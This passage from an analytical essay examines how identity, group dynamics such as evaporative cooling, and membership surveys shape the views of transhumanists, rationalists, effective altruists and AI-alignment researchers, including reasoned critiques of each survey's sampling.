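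Other readers with similar experiences came to different views. One had gone through much the same disillusionment but kept the label, because to them transhumanism meant thinking about what humanity might become, whether or not death could be cured. Another had worked in technology for years and also cared deeply about art. That second identity seems to be why this reader turned against AI altogether when it began to replace human creative work.

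People can also accept most of a movement's ideas but reject its name. Cannon (2016), in *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian*, calls the Singularity an important concept and is happy to be known as a transhumanist. But he worries that "Singularitarian" suggests someone who thinks the Singularity is inevitable and purely good, and who doesn't mind whether humans have a place in it. He also finds the word cumbersome. A survey of labels alone would not show how much he agrees with Singularitarians.

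### Bengio and the possibility of harm

Yoshua Bengio had more invested in AI than most, having begun his research career in 1986 and helped pioneer deep learning, the method behind modern AI. In August 2023, after changing his mind about the dangers, he tried to explain in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* why he had taken so long and why capable colleagues still disagreed. He says he read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns about losing control of superhuman AI, and understood the argument intellectually without taking in what it meant for his own career. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

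He also had reasons for this. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He expected society to benefit greatly from AI well before any danger arrived. He also thought that human-level AI would probably work quite differently from existing systems, so nobody could yet design safety mechanisms for it.

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, apparently without any fundamentally new design. Bengio had himself spent two years on an approach that might close the remaining gap. He lowered his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed an open letter calling for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

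Bengio writes that the change was painful because people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful. It is natural to brush doubts aside or reach for a reassuring argument. He told *Time* that it was like learning he had been building a bomb.

It is unclear how much of the delay was due to identity. Most of Bengio's old reasons depended on human-level AI being far away, which was a common view among experts in 2019, and he changed his mind soon after the evidence changed. A researcher with no career at stake might have done the same. Identity better explains why he could follow Russell's argument and still not ask what it implied about his own work. His case also shows a limit of the theory, since few people could have had more to lose and he still changed his mind within months.

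Bengio now has a stake in the opposite view. According to Fortune, he has since launched LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million in funding that aims to build a safe kind of AI. If new evidence suggested that the danger was small, he would again have a public position and an organisation to reconsider. He seems aware of this, since he says cognitive biases probably still affect his thinking and asks people on both sides, himself included, to examine what makes them certain.

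### Researchers who considered the risk and rejected it

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has taught machine learning to a very large online audience, took the question seriously in the same year and reached the opposite conclusion. In mid-2023, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, signed a statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ng responded in *Existential Risk?*, a letter in his newsletter, The Batch. He struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, but he respected both men and so felt obliged to keep an open mind. He arranged to talk to people who might explain the danger.

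By Halloween he had sought out such people and asked them how extinction could happen, but he remained unconvinced. In The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he concludes that extinction is unlikely and says that fear of it is scaring young people away from AI. If he is right that it scares them away, the warnings also affect who enters the field, leaving it with a larger share of people who don't believe them.

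Ng's career gave him as much reason as Bengio's to dismiss the danger. But he sought out the best-informed people who disagreed with him and asked for their reasons, which is roughly what a person should do to guard against that bias. Calling his conclusion denial requires evidence beyond the fact that it suited him. Ng has also questioned other people's motives. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him as saying that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. That may be true of some companies, but it doesn't affect whether the arguments about extinction risk are sound.

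Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has given more detailed reasons. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including LeCun's. He expects AI to develop gradually, with engineers fixing problems as they appear. He argues that an AI that tries to manipulate someone will have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will work like a spam filter. He also argues that technological threats have always led to countermeasures, and that no single actor will keep a decisive lead for long because breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry.

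This is a serious argument, but countermeasures take time, so it holds only if the first big failure leaves someone able to respond. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist on the pessimistic side, said on the same podcast that there is no second chance with an existential risk. Koçak and colleagues found that he and LeCun agree about the current state of the technology and how bad extinction would be, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. The researchers traced most disagreements in the podcast's existential-risk debate to forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, rather than to values or current facts.

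That pattern doesn't rule out identity investment, since people rarely cite their careers as a reason, and Koçak and colleagues point out that what speakers say need not match their private reasoning. It does mean that events could settle much of the dispute. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* calls the risk "absolutely real" but distant enough for work on both capabilities and safety to continue, a position that depends heavily on timing. Some people have changed position as their forecasts changed. The AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and safely, but in September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as reported in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

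### Evaporative cooling

A group can become more extreme even if none of its members do. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, compares this to letting the fastest atoms escape from a trap, which lowers the average energy of those that remain. Similarly, when a group suffers a setback, its most sceptical members are likely to leave first, so the remaining members believe more strongly on average.

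Yudkowsky offered this to supplement the usual explanation of why some cults seem to grow more fanatical after a failed prophecy. On the usual account, people who have given away their property can't bear to admit a mistake, so each comes to believe more strongly. The two mechanisms can work together, because the members with the least invested also lose the least by leaving.

Suppose ten members of a mailing list give different odds that the Singularity will arrive within twenty years, from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Suppose also that members leave if their estimate is more than 25 points below the group's average, perhaps because they are tired of being outnumbered.

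| Round | Members | Average estimate | Who then leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 55% | The members at 10% and 20% |
| 2 | 8 | 65% | The member at 30% |
| 3 | 7 | 70% | The member at 40% |
| 4 | 6 | 75% | Nobody |

The average rises by 20 points although nobody has changed their mind. The member at 40% starts close to the middle of the group and becomes an outlier only because others left. This effect can hide a sensible response to bad news. If a failed prediction first lowered everyone's estimate by five points, the same four people would leave and the average would end at 70%, still above the original 55%.

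Yudkowsky thought that once the moderates had left, a second process would take over, in which the remaining members hear arguments from only one side and may encourage one another to go further. He therefore advised groups not to eject a dissenter until well after it seems justified. He also saw a drawback to this, because he accepted the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's view that a technical field makes real progress only once its members can take shared knowledge for granted and stop explaining themselves to outsiders.

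Yudkowsky's examples are anecdotes. When followers of the novelist Ayn Rand learned of her affair with Nathaniel Branden, many left with Branden, and the institute that remained loyal to her was reportedly more fanatical afterwards. On a transhumanist mailing list that Yudkowsky belonged to, a few social democrats insulted every libertarian until most of them left or stopped posting, and the list moved substantially to the left. Yudkowsky witnessed the second case and it is plausible, but he didn't measure anyone's views before or after. The libertarians were the people under attack and not necessarily moderates, so the direction in which a group moves depends on whom it makes unwelcome.

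The research on failed prophecies is also weaker than the essay implies. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed to a 2011 *Slate* article by Vaughan Bell, which reported that many researchers had studied groups whose prophecies had failed since the 1950s. None of these groups zealously sought new members, according to Bell, and most adjusted their beliefs only slightly. This is mainly evidence against the older theory, which predicted more recruiting. But if groups usually change so little after a failed prophecy, evaporative cooling has less to explain.

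Sotala's cycle raises a different problem, because some of a mailing list's most committed members also leave, to work on the cause. If members more than 25 points above the average also leave in the example, those at 90% and 100% go in the first round, along with those at 10% and 20%. The average stays at 55%, so nobody else has a reason to leave.

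## Membership surveys: who transhumanists, rationalists and effective altruists are

First-person accounts come from the few members who thought their story was worth publishing. Surveys reach many more people, including those who joined without a major change in their views, and most use similar questions from year to year. But nearly all rely on convenience samples, so the way an organiser advertises a survey can affect the results about as much as the makeup of the membership does.

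### Transhumanists

The World Transhumanist Association (WTA) released its third member survey in January 2008. Reynolds (2008), a critic of the movement, noted in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* that 90% of respondents were male, but was more struck by their expectations. Almost a third thought that emerging technologies would cause an "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040", and only 46% believed that humans and posthumans could live together in one society. Reynolds took this to mean that a majority foresaw serious conflict. That slightly overstates the result, because those who didn't agree may have been unsure. Still, many members evidently supported the technologies while expecting a rough transition.

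A larger poll, funded by the transhumanist organisation Terasem, followed in July 2012. It had 49 questions, stayed open for about a week and drew 818 responses. Pellissier (2012) explains in *Transhumanists* that well-known transhumanists advertised it to thousands of followers on Facebook, Twitter and Google+, so it probably over-represents young people who spent a lot of time online. Of those who answered, 90.1% were male, 85.4% were White and 81.4% were not religious. More than half were under 30. The most common field of work was computing and mathematics (27.8%), followed by arts, design, entertainment and sport (13.0%).

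Pellissier, who was 60, had not expected people so young to care much about death, yet 80.4% of respondents named radical life extension as an ambition and 72.3% named immortality. Asked to pick one prediction for the next 50 to 100 years, 56.5% chose accelerating progress followed by the Singularity, and 3.7% chose human extinction, the main worry of the AI-safety community. Someone who thought the Singularity most likely might still have given extinction a substantial probability.

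Politics was the one subject on which Pellissier found no overwhelming majority. About 33% called themselves liberal, 27% libertarian, 17% socialist and 16% moderate. By 2012 the movement seems to have had the range of political views the WTA's founders had hoped for, though it remained very uniform in sex, race and religion.

Few transhumanists are religious, but the Mormon Transhumanist Association shows that a person can be both, at least when a group presents transhumanist ideas in the language of that person's faith. The association had 120 members at the end of 2010. In its member survey, 77% identified as theists and 77% belonged to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (Mormon Transhumanist Association, 2011). Members were mostly progressive or moderate on cultural questions, but on economic ones conservatives were the largest group, at 35%. Because the association exists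 for Mormons, these figures can't show how many religious people would join an ordinary transhumanist group.

Religious people may also be less hostile to these ideas than their absence suggests. In the research on mind uploading described earlier, people who believed in an afterlife were only slightly less approving than people who thought nothing survives death. A small average difference can still produce a very one-sided membership, because only the most enthusiastic people join. Suppose enthusiasm follows a bell curve in both groups, with the religious average 0.4 standard deviations below the non-religious one. If only people at least three standard deviations above the non-religious average join, a non-religious person is four times as likely to join as a religious one. The same arithmetic applies to any trait, so a lopsided membership is poor evidence that people in underrepresented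 groups dislike the ideas.

### Rationalists

Volunteers have surveyed LessWrong's users on and off since 2009. The first census got 166 responses, and later ones got 3,083 in 2016, 61 in 2020, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024 (results published in March 2025). These swings are a poor guide to the size of the community. The organiser of the 2024 census, for example, had a busy December and put less effort into advertising it. Readers of the related blog Astral Codex Ten, by contrast, all get its annual survey by email, and about 6,000 of them answered in 2024.

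The 2024 respondents had a median age of 31, and about half lived in the United States. About 58% worked or studied in computing, including 15% in AI. Most (91.6%) were male at birth. By gender, about 81% were men, 6.6% (18 people) were cisgender women and 5.1% (14 people) were transgender women. The 2023 figures were similar, with 89.3% male at birth and a median age of 29. That consistency is mildly reassuring, but both censuses recruited mainly through LessWrong and may have missed the same people.

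In politics, 36% chose "liberal", 28% "libertarian", 18% "social democrat" and 5% "conservative". About 63% grew up in families that were at least lukewarm theists, but only 9% were theists themselves. The census doesn't show whether people lost their faith before or after they found LessWrong, so we can't tell whether the community attracts atheists or produces them.

The most common way respondents had found LessWrong was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (22%), Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry Potter, followed by Astral Codex Ten and its predecessor, Slate Star Codex (17%). Ten years after its last chapter appeared, the novel was still the source for 8 of the 42 people who had arrived within the past year. These answers suggest that people who don't read fan fiction or long blog posts are much less likely to come across LessWrong, even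 if they would enjoy it.

Outsiders who judge such communities by their comment sections may also get the wrong idea of the membership, because the most vocal members can differ from the rest as much as the group differs from the public. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), based on 5,975 responses, describes comment sections on crime as full of demands for harsher punishment, yet 86% of respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter.

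### Intelligence and birth order

LessWrong users' reputation for extremely high IQs is based mostly on their own reports. The average in the 2024 census was 137.4, close to the 138 often quoted for the community. Roughly one person in 150 in the general population scores that high.

But only 66 of the 279 respondents gave an IQ, and people with an impressive score have more reason to remember and report it. If the other 213 averaged 125, the average for all 279 would be 128.

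The reported scores are probably also too high. A quarter of these people took their test before the age of 12, and childhood scores predict adult ones imperfectly. People who have taken several tests may also report their best result. If scores on these tests correlate at 0.8 with present ability, and people reported their scores because they were high, their expected IQ today is 100 + 0.8 × 37.4, or about 130, because some of them had a lucky day or developed early. Allowing for the people who gave no score would lower the community's average further. The correction to 130 is justified only to the extent that people answered because their scores were high. If they had answered regardless of their scores, test error would have raised some and lowered others, and the average would not need this correction.

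Scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, provide a rough check. The 73 people who reported a score on the 1,600-point version averaged 1,493, which is 2.1 standard deviations above the national average of around 1,050 (the standard deviation is about 210). That corresponds to an IQ of about 132, or about 125 after the same shrinkage. Both figures should be slightly higher because people who take the SAT are somewhat above average, but people with high scores may also have been more likely to report them. An average IQ of about 128 or a little lower therefore seems more realistic than 138, and would still put the typical member above roughly 97% of the population.

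Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, found a stranger pattern in his 2018 reader survey. Among respondents with exactly one sibling, roughly seven in ten were the older child.

The birth-order comparison uses only readers from two-child families. Counting firstborns in the whole sample would have been misleading, because every only child is a firstborn and some social classes have smaller families than others. Each two-child family has one older and one younger child, so a blog that appealed equally to both should have about 50% of each among these readers. In a group of 1,000, chance alone would rarely move the share outside 47% to 53%. Wealth, ethnicity and parents' education, the usual explanations for an unusual readership, wouldn't explain a larger imbalance either, because both children have the same parents.

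A ratio of seven to three means older siblings were about 2.3 times as likely as younger ones to end up in the sample. Intelligence can't easily account for that, because large population studies usually find that firstborns score only a point or two higher on IQ tests. With a gap of 1.5 points, firstborns would outnumber second-borns by about 1.4 to 1 even among people three standard deviations above average. Something else about growing up as the older child may make people more likely to read this kind of writing, or perhaps more willing to fill in a long questionnaire. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, although either would be a real effect of birth order.

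### Effective altruists

Effective altruists are the best surveyed of the three groups. The latest available EA Survey, from 2024, had 2,078 respondents, and Rethink Priorities has comparable figures going back ten years. The table compares the 2024 survey with the Terasem poll and the LessWrong census.

| | Transhumanists, 2012 | Rationalists, 2024 | Effective altruists, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
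| Respondents | 818 | 279 | 2,078 |
| Men | 90% | 81% | 69% |
| White | 85% | 82% | 75% |
| Median age | 20s | 31 | 31 |
| Libertarian | 27% | 28% | 7% |

The groups differ widely. Men outnumbered women by about nine to one in the Terasem poll, but by 2.6 to one in the EA Survey. Libertarians made up more than a quarter of the other two samples but are a small minority in EA, where 70% of respondents leaned left, 12% were in the centre and 4.5% leaned right. About 46% of EA respondents were vegan or vegetarian, which makes sense in a movement that also works on animal welfare. So although many effective altruists worry about AI, a survey of them can't stand in for a survey of people who do.

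Education also strongly influences who joins. Of the respondents who named a university, almost 30% had attended one of the world's top 25 and almost 80% one of the top 200. This is partly because EA organisations have concentrated their outreach on highly ranked universities, so the figures reflect who heard of the movement as well as who liked it.

How people hear of EA has changed a lot. In 2014, LessWrong was the largest source, named by 39% of respondents. By 2024 its share had fallen to single digits, and the main sources were personal contacts (18%), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (16%) and books, articles or blog posts (13%). Rethink Priorities' researchers judged from respondents' written answers that 55% had first heard of EA through some form of outreach, and the other 45% in ways that nobody in the movement had planned, such as a conversation with a friend.

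These percentages depend on how people found the survey. Of the respondents, 18.5% came to it through 80,000 Hours. Without them, the share who first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours drops from 15.8% to 11.5%. Excluding those who came from Astral Codex Ten lowers that blog's share from 8.4% to 4.6%. The researchers also suspect that less committed members are less likely to respond, but they can't correct for this because no full list of effective altruists exists.

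Men and women tend to find effective altruism (EA) in different ways. About a quarter of women first heard of EA from someone they knew, compared with 15% of men. Men were about three times as likely as women to have heard of it from Astral Codex Ten and twice as likely to have heard of it from LessWrong. Recruiting through those sites will therefore bring in mostly men, regardless of what women think of EA's ideas.

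### Are more women joining, or are more leaving?

Women make up a larger share of people who joined EA recently than of people who joined long ago. The movement may have become better at recruiting women, or women may leave sooner, so that the older cohorts once included more of them. The trend in the overall figures helps distinguish between these explanations.

| Year | Women | White | Median age |
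|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 22.5% | – | 25 |
| 2017 | 26.1% | 88.5% | 27 |
| 2018 | 29.8% | 83.4% | 28 |
| 2019 | 27.5% | 80.5% | 28 |
| 2020 | 26.5% | 81.5% | 27 |
| 2022 | 29.3% | 78.0% | 29 |
| 2024 | 26.3% | 75.0% | 31 |

The overall share of women rose until 2018, while LessWrong was becoming a less important source of recruits, and has since fluctuated without any lasting increase. If recruitment of women had kept improving and women stayed as long as men, each new cohort should have raised that share.

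Heavier attrition among women would produce this pattern. Suppose 35 women and 65 men join every year, and each year 80% of the women and 86% of the men stay. After five years, a cohort that started with 35% women has 27%, and after ten years it has 21%. The community as a whole settles at 27%, close to the real figure. Every survey would then find a higher share of women among newcomers than among long-standing members, but the overall share would not grow.

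Attendance records from London show a similar pattern. According to *Why do EA events attract more men than women?*, 681 men and 601 women came to at least one Effective Altruism London event between 2016 and 2018, but 31% of the men came back, compared with 20% of the women. Only 12 women attended seven or more events, compared with 44 men, which gives women a staying ratio, as defined earlier, of about 0.3. Women made up 47% of all attendees but 21% of those who attended at least seven events.

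Women were about as likely as men to attend talks and reading groups, but made up only about a third of attendance at socials in 2017 and 2018. Some of the women who stopped coming to events may have stayed involved in the movement by reading about EA or donating.

The researcher behind the London figures held two discussions, one with four men and one with three women including herself, to find out why women did not return. Both groups valued the ideas, friendships and career help, and complained about lack of time and feeling underinformed. The women also described some minor harassment and discomfort with anti-feminist views, but said these had little effect on their attendance. However, the women were all among the most frequent attendees, so they were the women least likely to have been driven away by such things. The researcher recognised this and recommended interviewing women who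 had stopped coming.

More recent figures show a small gap in the same direction. In the 2024 EA Survey, men rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.24 out of 10, compared with 6.88 for everyone else. Men also thought they were slightly more likely to still be involved in three years (5.58 against 5.41 on a seven-point scale). The survey probably misses the people with the worst experiences, because everyone who answered was still involved enough to take it. *History of diversity efforts and trends in EA* (Wise, 2025) reports that women and non-binary attendees at the 2023 EA Global conferences rated the events 4.46 out of 5 for being welcoming, compared with 4.56 for men.

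Wise also reports that people who first got involved in 2024 were markedly more balanced by gender than the newcomers in the 2022 survey. This is the best evidence that recruitment has improved, since both groups were new when they answered and attrition had had little time to affect them. However, each survey includes fairly few newcomers, and Wise warns that the change may fade if women are more likely to leave.

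Attrition therefore fits the pattern since 2018 better, although recruitment probably improved before then and may have improved again in 2024. A change in who answers the survey could also have contributed. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of women who answered fell by 47% and the number of men by 39%, and nobody knows how many of those who stopped answering had left EA and how many had ignored the survey.

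Newer cohorts include a smaller share of White people, as they do of men, but unlike the overall share of men, the overall White share has also fallen, from 88.5% in 2017 to 75% in 2024. A constant difference in attrition would not cause such a steady fall, so recruitment has probably changed. White and non-White respondents were also about equally satisfied and equally likely to expect to stay. One possible cause is the growth of 80,000 Hours, which introduced 22% of non-White respondents to EA but only 13% of White ones. The spread of groups and conferences to Latin America, India and the Philippines may also have contributed.

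The movement has tried many ways to attract and keep a wider range of people, including mentoring for women, travel grants and changes to the wording of job advertisements. Wise's history lists dozens of these attempts, but few had a comparison group, so it is hard to say which worked. *Bridging EA's Gender Gap* reports that 60 participants at a 2023 conference in Rotterdam discussed the shortage of women and suggested different outreach, more women in visible positions and a friendlier atmosphere. These suggestions are reasonable guesses, but they came from people who had stayed in the movement long enough to attend a conference.

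### Why people leave

Estimates of how many people leave EA vary with the definition of leaving. *EA Survey 2018*, by Rethink Priorities, quotes a 2014 calculation by Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, that 5.8% of members stopped donating each year. At that rate, 74% would still be giving after five years. Tracking people through the EA Survey gives lower retention figures. Only about 27% of email addresses reappear in later surveys, but many people change their address or skip a year. A better method compares how many people from each joining year keep answering, and suggests that about 60% are still involved after four or five years.

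*More empirical data on 'value drift'* uses a stricter definition, counting people as having dropped out only if they have stopped both engaging with the community and working on anything it considers high-impact. It reviews several samples and revises the estimated drop-out rate for highly engaged people downwards. This could be because commitment keeps people in, or because people who were going to leave anyway never became highly engaged.

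Most of the reported reasons for leaving effective altruism come from people who stayed. For *Retention in EA*, West (2021) interviewed about 20 people who knew about retention, mostly local group organisers. The four main reasons they gave were being unable to contribute, a poor cultural fit or personal conflict, major life events such as having a child, and burnout or poor mental health. In the 2019 EA Survey, 421 respondents each described someone they knew who had disengaged. The most common explanations were a lack of interest in the ideas (31%), bad experiences with other effective altruists (30%), a lack of concrete ways to act on the ideas (28%) and a lack of interested friends (25%).

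Friends who stayed may not know the real reason, and people who are leaving may give a polite one. But when the person who left had been highly engaged, respondents cited lack of interest much less often, and bad experiences and changes in life circumstances more often. That fits the stories of committed transhumanists who left but kept most of the ideas. Among current members in 2019 whose interest had declined, the most common reason given was becoming too busy (18%), compared with 12% for disagreement about which causes EA favoured.

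Women in the same survey were more likely than men to say that EA being elitist, undiverse or unwelcoming kept them from getting more involved. But the the barrier women listed most often was a shortage of suitable jobs, which was also among the most common for men. EA encourages people to devote their careers to it but can employ only some of them, so it will disappoint many of its keenest recruits.

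The EA community also suffered a severe shock in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's best-known donors, was later convicted of fraud. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) reports average satisfaction of 6.99 out of 10 shortly after the collapse and 6.77 about a year later. By then, 39% of respondents said they had become less engaged over the past year, and 29% more engaged. Nearly a third had stopped mentioning "EA" while still promoting its ideas, much as some transhumanists kept their views and dropped the name. Average satisfaction in the 2024 EA Survey was 7.11, which suggests some recovery, though the least satisfied people may have left by then.

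Some of the dissatisfaction concerned the movement's growing focus on AI and the far future. In 2024, members who gave AI risk a high priority were more satisfied with the community than those who gave it a low one, while strong supporters of global health were less satisfied than moderate ones. If dissatisfied people leave, EA should lose the members who care most about poverty and become more concerned with AI through evaporative cooling. Yet members' expectations of staying hardly varied with the priority they gave AI risk. Either the dissatisfaction is too mild to drive many people out, or the people it drove out had left before the survey.

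## Surveys of people who work on existential risk and AI alignment

The EA Survey includes both people who donate to malaria charities and people who have spent ten years on AI alignment. Surveys limited to people who work on existential risk are rarer and smaller, and their results depend even more on how the organisers found respondents. Open Philanthropy, one of the main funders of these communities, picked respondents by hand for a survey in late 2020.

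### The people Open Philanthropy chose

Open Philanthropy wanted people who were doing, or considering, the work its longtermist staff thought most important, mostly on risks from advanced AI, on biosecurity and on building up the communities themselves. Staff asked well-connected advisers in each field to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable. As a rough guide, advisers were to recommend someone if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep that person from being shut out of the field. Staff also looked for people whose prospects had come to seem much better since mid-2017.

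Of the 242 people invited, 217 answered. Each could take $200 or give it to charity in return for filling in a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. The response rate was 90%, so the results should describe the invited group well. But who was invited depended on whom the advisers knew, and some advisers worked for organisations that the survey asked about.

In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and 39% had a doctorate or were working on one. About 68% had studied science, engineering or another technical subject, compared with roughly 45% of Harvard undergraduates in 2015. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because Rose counted technical degrees at any level, while the Harvard figure covers only undergraduates.

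Counting only first degrees, 44% had gone to a top-15 university, compared with about 15% of respondents to the 2019 EA Survey. By the odds rule from the first section, some process between joining EA and reaching Open Philanthropy's list favoured these graduates by about 4.5 to 1. Employers may prefer them, they may be better at the work, or the advisers may have known more of them.

The median respondent first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20, and 27% had heard of them by 18. On average, respondents thought 16 would have been the best age, often because they would then have chosen a different subject at university. Much of the outreach took place at universities, so these ages don't show that older people are less receptive. Student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40% to 55% of the credit that respondents gave to all EA groups.

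### What they credited and what they disliked

Open Philanthropy asked in several ways what had helped respondents do more good. Respondents first named, from memory, the four factors that had most set them apart from peers of similar ability and background. About half of the 867 answers, such as a supportive family or an open-minded temperament, had no clear connection with effective altruism or related communities. Respondents then rated a list of 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups on a scale from "hindered a lot" to "helped a lot".

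Seven items did well on nearly every measure:

- 80,000 Hours
- the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences
- local and university EA groups
- the Future of Humanity Institute
- the writings of Nick Bostrom
- the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky
- the writings of the philosopher Peter Singer

OpenAI, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, did well on only some measures. OpenAI's position was due largely to its own employees, whose answers Open Philanthropy gave extra weight because its advisers considered their careers especially valuable. The survey took place before a group of OpenAI staff left to form Anthropic.

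Two of the three authors on the list, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, came out of the Extropian circle of the 1990s. Yet Open Philanthropy reports that only a few respondents mentioned transhumanism or futurism when describing how they first encountered these ideas, while more mentioned rationality or existential risk. Transhumanists from that circle were evidently still drawing people in twenty years later, but mostly through their work on other subjects.

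The rankings depend heavily on the form of the question. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents saw its name on a list, but 13th or 15th when they answered from memory. Rose advises readers to ignore Open Philanthropy's ranking, partly because the foundation ran the survey and could see who gave each answer. Respondents may also have been polite about other organisations whose staff they knew.

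Respondents were more critical of rationalist organisations and writings. The survey asked how they felt about each of the 34 items and encouraged them to criticise even on a gut feeling. Rose classed ten items as rationalist or close to it. On average, these drew a larger share of negative feelings than the others and more reports of having hindered someone. There were exceptions, and the item with the worst score was not a rationalist one. Reports of harm were also rare for nearly every item. Some rationalist items still ranked among the most helpful, so such material seems to attract some people strongly and irritate others.

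The survey doesn't measure how many people an item drove away. Rose warns that it consists mainly of success stories, because anyone whom these communities had wholly put off would not have been invited. An item that helped 20 people and drove away 200 would look as good in these results as one that helped 20 and drove away nobody. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), people in the field often listed insularity and the pushing of "weird or extreme views" among the movement's mistakes. They may be right, but the interviews, like the survey, covered people who stayed.

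The survey is also dated. Respondents had typically first heard of the ideas in 2015, and Rose thinks most of the influences they reported took effect between 2015 and 2018. Someone who became worried about AI after using ChatGPT may have entered the field without encountering any of the 34 items.

### Alignment researchers who volunteered

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes two 2024 surveys, one of about 125 alignment researchers and the other of about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment. AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, recruited nearly all the respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. It promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent.

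The $40 donations may have affected who answered. One respondent, Williams, heard about the survey on the Slack channel of AI Safety Camp, a training programme then short of money, and was keen to earn it the donation. Williams also doubted having done enough to count as an alignment researcher. The camp received 37 of the 93 donations from the alignment survey. Another reader gave up partway through the survey and suspected that those who finished were mostly junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Respondents included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, so the sample was certainly not made up of casual readers, though it may still have leaned towards newcomers.

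Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, whereas most of the effective altruists were over 30. About 55% of the researchers called themselves at least somewhat politically progressive, compared with about 80% of the effective altruists. Four researchers, or about 3%, were conservatives.

AE Studio's figures for gender are harder to interpret. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that the sample was 84% male and that men outnumbered women by about nine to one. If everyone else was a woman, the ratio would be only about five to one. Both figures can be right if about 9% were women and the remaining 7% gave another answer or none, which would mean roughly 105 men, 12 women and 8 others. If the nine-to-one figure is wrong, there could be as many as 20 women.

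AE Studio reports that women were more likely than men to want the field to draw on more disciplines, and slightly less likely to think that alignment researchers need a background in computing, mathematics or engineering. So few women responded that two or three different answers could noticeably change these results.

### Personality and moral views

Respondents also filled in a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. Alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism (sensitivity to negative emotion), openness to new ideas, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest difference in neuroticism. They scored slightly lower on agreeableness, but the difference was not significant. Effective altruists were more agreeable and more conscientious than the alignment researchers.

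AE Studio suggests that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to the subject. The work could also cause it, since thinking about extinction every day might make anyone more anxious, as it did Kaj Sotala. Age is another possible explanation, because young adults tend to score higher on neuroticism than older people, but it would not explain the high conscientiousness, since that trait usually increases with age. Whatever the cause, the high neuroticism seems at odds with the suggestion, discussed earlier, that people in AI safety are unusually able to face warnings of catastrophe.

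The comparison with the public is rough. AE Studio took its population figures from the paper that validated the questionnaire, and the participants in that study may have differed from alignment researchers in age, education and nationality.

On a moral questionnaire, both groups scored low on tradition and high on compassion, and their liberty scores were spread around the middle of the scale. Effective altruists scored higher than alignment researchers on compassion and lower on liberty. The difference in liberty fits the membership surveys, in which libertarians were much more common on LessWrong than in EA. But AE Studio recruited the alignment researchers mainly through LessWrong, so its sample may be more liberty-minded than the field as a whole.

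AE Studio could use these personality and moral scores to predict researchers' positions on alignment questions better than chance. The liberty score best predicted support for a pause in AI development, which more than 60% of the researchers favoured. A change in who enters the field might therefore change its views, even if the arguments stayed the same. But AE Studio calls its project exploratory, and anyone who tests many traits against many opinions in a sample of 125 will find some links by accident.

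### What members think their peers value

AE Studio asked respondents which single quality does most to make a person effective, and how they thought their community would answer. Effective altruists predicted that their community would choose high intelligence about 2.5 times as often as they chose it themselves. They also underestimated how much others valued work ethic, collaboration and people skills. Alignment researchers made the same kind of error, but a smaller one. Berg and colleagues give the 2.5 figure without distinguishing the two samples, so it appears to describe alignment researchers although it came from the effective altruists.

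The ratio may also overstate how wrong people were. Suppose 30% of members choose intelligence, 25% choose work ethic, and the rest choose various other qualities. Intelligence is the most common answer, so a well-informed member asked to name one quality for the whole community should name it. If 75% of members do so, they have guessed correctly, but the guesses still exceed the real answers by a factor of 2.5. AE Studio recognises the general difficulty and suggests that a future survey could ask people to predict the full spread of answers.

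Alignment researchers' answers to a question about timing are better evidence that they misjudge one another. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people in all areas, within five years, but they thought their colleagues generally did.

If the community seems more preoccupied with brilliance than it is, capable people who don't consider themselves brilliant may never apply. That misperception would be fairly easy to correct. AE Studio's survey can't show whether people are deterred this way, because everyone who answered had already joined.

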